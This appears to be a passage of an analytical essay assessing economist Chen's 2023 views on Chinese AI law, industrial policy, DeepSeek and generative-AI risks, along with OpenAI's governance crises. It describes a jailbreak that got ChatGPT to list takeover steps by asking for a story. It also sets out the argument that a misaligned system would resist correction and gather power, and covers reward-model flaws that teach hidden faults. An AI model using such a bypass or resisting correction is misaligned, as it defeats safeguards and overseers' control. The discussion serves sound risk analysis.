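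Chen again starts with existing law when he discusses false information, security and privacy. He argues that officials should first try to interpret it to fit a new problem and legislate only where this fails, because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can respond. He points to several Chinese rules already in force, including those on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated and AI-altered media.

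He is less patient about copyright, where he wants legal norms as soon as possible on the use of training material and on whether AI output deserves protection. On the second question, he would weigh originality against a fair balance of interests, since companies that spend huge sums on AI might otherwise get nothing for its output. Soon afterwards, in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court applied existing law to recognise a user's copyright in a picture made with Stable Diffusion, because the choice of prompts and settings reflected the user's own intellectual work. The ruling bound only the parties, but it suggests that Chen's preference for interpreting existing law could have extended to copyright.

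China soon added rules. Its interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Ministries and agencies issued both, which made them quicker to adopt than a statute and easier to correct. Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) reports Yao Xu's argument for continuing to regulate in quick, small steps.

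Chen's own journal has published a similar but less restrictive view. Simon Chesterman (2025), in *从伦理到法律* ("From Ethics to Law"), says people often exaggerate the need for new AI rules and approves of examining each area of activity separately, but he wants a few new rules that apply everywhere, mainly to keep humans in control. This is a reasonable objection to Chen's approach, because an official who fills gaps one at a time may never ask whether anybody should build a certain kind of system.

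By June 2026 China had committed to drafting an AI law, according to Sun Xiaoxia's *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation", 2026). Sun, a legal scholar at Zhejiang University, distinguishes what a system can do from how well it understands and judges. A system that acts well but judges badly may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital. Sun therefore wants rules to differ by field, putting human judgement ahead of efficiency in courts and schools and allowing more freedom to pursue efficiency in media and industry.

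Sun also warns against legislating out of fear, arguing that people commit a conjunction fallacy when they imagine bias, unemployment, leaks of private data and superintelligence all arriving together, because several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them is to happen. But lawmakers also need to know the chance that at least one will happen. If five independent risks each have a 30% chance, the chance of all five is about 0.2%, while the chance of at least one is 83%. Chen's method of dealing with each gap separately does not depend on either number, but someone has to notice each gap in time.

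The European Union chose a general statute, the AI Act of 2024, which imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Sun criticises it for classifying systems by where people use them and neglecting the systems' capability and maturity. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) reports that the European Parliament adopted its position on the revision in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The member states had agreed theirs two weeks earlier, leaving the two sides to negotiate a final text. The need to revise the law before its main duties apply supports Chen's warning about the pace of technology.

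In the United States, states began to fill the gaps. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Chen's advice is easiest to follow where one government decides what counts as a gap, but American politicians disagree about who should decide.

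Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025) call the European approach paternalistic and liken the American one to a night watchman. They see a third approach in both China and Britain, where the regulator acts more like a partner. Chen shares the night watchman's caution about new laws but proposes a much more active industrial policy.

### Support without copying

Chen thinks China needs industrial policy because its position in 2023 was weak. Foreign teams had invented nearly all the main algorithms and architectures, and China had little capacity to design and make advanced chips. He distinguishes between picking winners, where a government supports particular industries or companies, and creating good conditions for competition so that the best companies prevail. He prefers the second, citing a study of Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007 by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. It found that state support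 did more for productivity in competitive industries and when governments spread it across companies. These findings leave room for supporting a chosen industry, but they favour keeping its companies in competition with one another.

Chen was responding to local governments that had begun backing efforts to match ChatGPT. In February 2023, for instance, Beijing's economic planners promised to help leading companies build comparable models. Chen objects that the technology was still changing quickly, so a company paid to match ChatGPT might commit to a method that was about to become outdated. He would have governments support several technical approaches at once and provide computing power and open-source platforms that all developers can use.

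For computing power, he recommends research on chips and quantum computers, more cloud services, and data centres in western China, where costs are lower. The emphasis on quantum computers fits poorly with the rest of his advice because it bets on one technical route. He admits that researchers could hardly use their theoretical power in practice, and proposes finding ways to convert ordinary computing problems into quantum ones. DeepSeek later made its savings using conventional processors.

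Chen argues for Chinese open-source communities on grounds of security of supply, because Chinese companies have little influence in foreign ones and a change in foreign policy could cut off their access. He cites an earlier warning about this by Wu, who later welcomed DeepSeek as a Chinese contribution to open source. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个"首次"* (2025) ("DeepSeek Achieves Three 'Firsts'"), a policy brief on a Commerce Ministry website, likewise urges China to use the momentum of open models to spread AI more widely.

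The brief also notes that the Open Source Initiative, which defines "open source", requires AI developers to disclose their code, parameters and details of their training data. Many so-called open models, including DeepSeek's, come without the data. These models give a company only part of the independence Chen wants. Once it has downloaded the parameters, it can keep using and adapting the model even if relations between countries deteriorate, but without the data it can't reproduce the model from scratch or check everything that went into it.

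### A Chinese DARPA

Chen also suggests a coordinating agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. He says China publishes many AI papers and files many patents, but its universities have little contact with industry and rival companies rarely cooperate. The agency would have considerable independence, few layers of management and programme managers who choose important projects. It would bring in specialists from companies, research institutes and government, and later help commercialise the results through tenders and purchases.

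Choosing projects is compatible with his objection to picking winners if the agency chooses a problem, not a company or a design, and lets rival teams try to solve it. DARPA has often worked this way. In 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a desert course first, but none came close to finishing. It doubled the prize the next year, and five vehicles finished.

Chen wants his agency to gather people from competing organisations for joint projects, which could easily conflict with his aim of protecting a variety of routes. If five independent teams each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, so a single combined team would need better odds than that to justify replacing them. Pooling may be worth it for a very expensive chip factory, but for model design it would reduce variety. He could avoid most of the conflict by requiring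 the agency to fund at least two separate teams on each problem and to buy the results in open competition.

DeepSeek's history supports Chen's general preference for competition. A government choosing companies to build a Chinese ChatGPT in early 2023 would have been unlikely to start with an investment fund like High-Flyer, which founded DeepSeek. Yu describes High-Flyer as pursuing research into human-level AI, not just replicating ChatGPT, which is also close to what Chen was recommending.

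### Foreign architectures and the gap with the United States

Chen predicted that if China simply followed existing algorithms and architectures, it could become dependent on them and find it very hard to overtake the leaders. His example was the Soviet Union, which tried to copy American semiconductors in the 1960s. It lacked the conditions to make full use of the technology, and in his account copying damaged the country's own research.

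DeepSeek adopted the transformer and improved it. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, less than 6%, for each token, because it sends the token to a few specialised parts of the network, an idea Google researchers had used years before. DeepSeek also saved memory by compressing the keys and values that a transformer stores for earlier words. Soviet engineers had to reconstruct products whose makers kept the manufacturing methods secret, while Chinese engineers could read the papers, run the code and change the design. Copying of this kind can be a way to learn, and Chen's warning applies only to companies that do nothing more than copy.

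In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, to calculate how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. China has thus overtaken the United States in open models but has not caught up with the best closed ones. Chen was right that overtaking would be hard, but following a foreign architecture has not kept China far behind.

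Open models from China have also influenced American companies. In spring 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced the company's first open model since GPT-2 in 2019. Goldman writes that competition from DeepSeek was apparently the immediate cause.

Chen's concern about chips has held up better. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The US government banned the chip's sale to China in October 2023. Wu describes DeepSeek's approach as using software to make up for hardware. This approach has limits as long as American companies can get more chips. If a Chinese laboratory has half as many processors as an American rival and doubles its efficiency, it catches up. Once the Chinese laboratory publishes its method, the American one can use it too and regain a twofold lead.

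## OpenAI's crises and the debate over AI risk, as Chen explains them

Chen's advice to start from existing law works well for harms familiar to lawmakers, such as fraud and defamation. It helps less with the risk that people might lose control of AI, which has divided AI researchers and companies since 2023. Chinese-language searches found no column by Chen on OpenAI's crises or the movements around them, so this section draws his view of safety only from "Beyond ChatGPT".

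### The seven problems

Chen lists seven problems with generative AI: unemployment, inequality, monopoly, intellectual property, security and privacy, ethics, and energy use. Chen introduces the list with a reference to Daron Acemoglu's "Harms of AI" (2021), which discusses many of the same problems, including weaker competition, lost privacy and lower wages. The list omits existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This omission was normal for an economist in February 2023, before two open letters in March and May led newspapers to cover the risk of extinction.

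The idea had already appeared in Chinese scholarship, however. Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, wrote in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence") that further progress might produce a superintelligence able to dominate, enslave or even destroy humans. Han remained optimistic because people also improve their own intellect as they build better machines. That is weak reassurance if the machines improve much faster than people do, and OpenAI's largest model grew about 1,500-fold between 2018 and 2020.

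Chen traces several of his seven problems to the training material that a generative model recombines. He thinks the model's creativity is only apparent because it works this way, and quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's description of ChatGPT as high-tech plagiarism. He says the model produces false information because it recombines text without judging whether the result is reasonable, and he attributes discrimination to prejudices in the human works it learned from. The other problems on his list start with a user or a company, and none starts with a system pursuing an aim of its own.

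This is hard to reconcile with his account of production, where generative AI makes judgements and delivers results without a human decision in between. If a machine can't tell whether its output is reasonable, it is risky to remove the person who can. Chen's two claims together support human oversight, but he doesn't combine them.

### False information, misuse and privacy

The Chinese word in Chen's fifth heading, 安全, can mean safety or security. He uses it to cover false information and criminal misuse, and adds privacy as a related problem.

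Chen argues that ChatGPT can mislead people more than a search engine because it answers directly and gives no sources. This was true of ChatGPT, but Microsoft's new Bing, which he discusses elsewhere in the article, already included links in its answers. He also treats "hallucination" and "stochastic parroting" as the same thing. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. "Stochastic parrot" is a critical description of language models in general, as programs that string words together without understanding them. A model could fit that description and still give a correct answer.

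On misuse, Chen warns that criminals can forge text, pictures and video more cheaply for fraud, threats and defamation. He cites Stable Diffusion, which people used to make large numbers of pornographic images after its developers released it openly in 2022. The example is awkward for Chen because he wants China to build its own open-source communities. A company can block users or add filters when it runs a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Chen discusses the benefits of openness under industrial policy and this risk under safety, but never compares them.

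Chen's privacy examples are real but inexact. He writes that users' private information came out during the training of GPT-2, but Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted private information from the finished model, which had learned from public web pages, not from its users' conversations. Of the 1,800 suspicious outputs they checked, more than 600 repeated training text word for word, including some people's contact details.

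Chen then says that most newer products encrypt their output or add noise to it, but that researchers can still recover the original data. In the study he cites, also by Carlini and colleagues, the researchers did not defeat any such protection. They studied diffusion models, which use noise to generate pictures, not to protect data. They searched Stable Diffusion's output for 350,000 often-repeated training images and recovered about a hundred, or 0.03%. That rate is low, but a recovered image can still expose the person in it.

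### Bias and improper output

In discussing ethics, Chen reports a test by Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, in which ChatGPT supposedly said that only white men become scientists. Piantadosi had asked for a program to judge from race and gender whether someone would be a good scientist, and ChatGPT wrote one that approved only white men. The prompt invited a prejudiced answer, but a careful assistant would have refused or explained that race and gender don't determine ability.

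Chen adds that image generators asked for lawyers or chief executives produced almost only white people. He cites a *New Yorker* article about an artificial version of the late chef Anthony Bourdain's voice, and names Bourdain as its author. But the claim was broadly right, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its image generator DALL·E 2 showed too many white people by default.

Chen then gives an example of improper remarks, which is his only mention of humanity's destruction. He writes that when a user told ChatGPT to set aside its restrictions and provide a plan to destroy humanity, it did so. He is probably describing an episode from December 2022, when the engineer Zac Denham made such a request and ChatGPT refused. Denham then asked for a story in which an AI took over a fictional world, and ChatGPT provided the steps. The trick worked because ChatGPT had been trained to refuse certain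 kinds of request, and asking for a story didn't resemble any of them.

### Energy

Chen reports that training GPT-3 took 190,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and, at 0.785 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, produced 149.2 tonnes of the gas. The multiplication is correct, but the electricity figure is too low. One can check it against the 3,640 days of computing he reports for GPT-3. Microsoft used Nvidia V100 processors, each of which can do at most an eighth of the quadrillion operations a second behind that number and draws about 300 watts, so:

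3,640 × 8 = 29,120 processor-days ≈ 699,000 processor-hours

699,000 hours × 0.3 kilowatts ≈ 210,000 kilowatt-hours

So Chen's figure is plausible only if every processor ran at its theoretical maximum speed throughout, which never happens. David Patterson and colleagues (2021) used a realistic speed and estimated 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours and, assuming cleaner electricity than Chen did, 552 tonnes of emissions.

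Chen also counts only the energy used in training. Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. A day with a billion queries would therefore use 340,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly twice Chen's figure for training GPT-3. Chen was right to expect energy use to become a large problem, but much of that energy goes to running the models for users.

### Loss of control

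Chen's policy proposals contain nothing specific on discrimination, carbon emissions or a chatbot that plans humanity's destruction.

If the plan is only an offensive text, this hardly matters, because companies can improve their filters. But a model might also give someone workable instructions for a biological weapon, which would be misuse in Chen's sense, though far worse than the crimes he describes. A system that can act through computers might also pursue a destructive aim on its own, which none of his seven headings covers.

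The argument that this could happen starts with reward models. Their scores capture what developers want only imperfectly, so a system trained on them may learn a different aim. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and if nobody can switch the system off. A very capable system with the wrong aim would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and people who lost control of it might never regain it. Sceptics doubt that trained networks have such stable aims, or that one could gain so much power before anyone stopped it.

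Chen calls generative AI a possible turning point from specialised to general AI, but he doesn't ask whether more general systems would bring different risks. His trust in training with human feedback is also hard to reconcile with his own example of the destruction plan, which shows that a user could get around that training with a few sentences.

Sun, writing three years later, does include loss of control, in the form of AI that weakens people's autonomy or comes to dominate them. But he traces many AI risks to a mismatch between what a system can do and how well it judges. That mismatch explains the false information Chen discusses well, since a chatbot writes fluently about things it can't assess. It explains loss of control less well, because a system could judge its situation perfectly and still pursue goals its makers don't share.

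### Altman's dismissal

The disagreement over such risks became widely known on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. He returned five days later. Fortune China (2023) wrote that the board's reasons were not publicly known, but that several reports attributed the dismissal to worries about AI's dangers. It described a conflict between "accelerationists", who welcome powerful AI, and "doomers", who fear that it threatens human survival.

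People often associate two movements with these camps. Effective altruism uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and some of its supporters give priority to AI risk, partly because of the expected death toll. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than most charities could hope to prevent. However, nobody can measure the probability, and at one in a million the expected number falls to 8,000.

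Supporters of effective accelerationism, a name that parodies effective altruism, want AI developed as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen, who had published a 5,200-word manifesto for technology that October, posted the movement's name in celebration the day after the dismissal. Andreessen argues that delay also kills people, namely those AI could have saved. This is a serious point about medicine, but it doesn't justify risking a catastrophe that would kill those people too.

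The people involved don't fit neatly into the two camps. Fortune China describes Elon Musk, who left OpenAI in 2018, as a leader of the doomers. In March 2023 Musk signed a call for a six-month pause, but he launched an AI company, xAI, the same year. Altman, supposedly on the other side, signed a statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

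Later evidence also makes the dismissal look less like a conflict over ideas. The board had said Altman was not consistently candid with it. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety was therefore part of the dispute, but the directors' main complaint was that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them.

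These events also tested Chen's view that Microsoft could limit its exposure to OpenAI's risks by not taking a controlling stake. The arrangement limited Microsoft's formal control much more than its exposure. Microsoft had no board seat and could not prevent Altman's dismissal, yet billions of its dollars and several of its products depended on the company. It offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept.

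### The superalignment team

OpenAI had set up its superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of making AI systems pursue what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Human feedback becomes unreliable for such systems. A labeller can tell which of two short summaries is better, but may miss a fault in one of two 10,000-line programs. If the labeller prefers the faulty program because it looks tidier, training teaches the model to write tidy programs with hidden faults.

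The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His account is stronger evidence of a conflict over safety than Altman's dismissal, because Leike named the resources in dispute.

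In an essay of 6 September 2026, Jakub Pachocki admits that no laboratory has solved how to monitor and align advanced AI systems, according to *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* ("OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm"; Guancha, 2026). One difficulty is that a model's reasoning now mixes with its use of outside tools and its exchanges with people and thousands of other AI agents, which makes it harder to preserve a private scratchpad that shows overseers how the model actually reached its decision.
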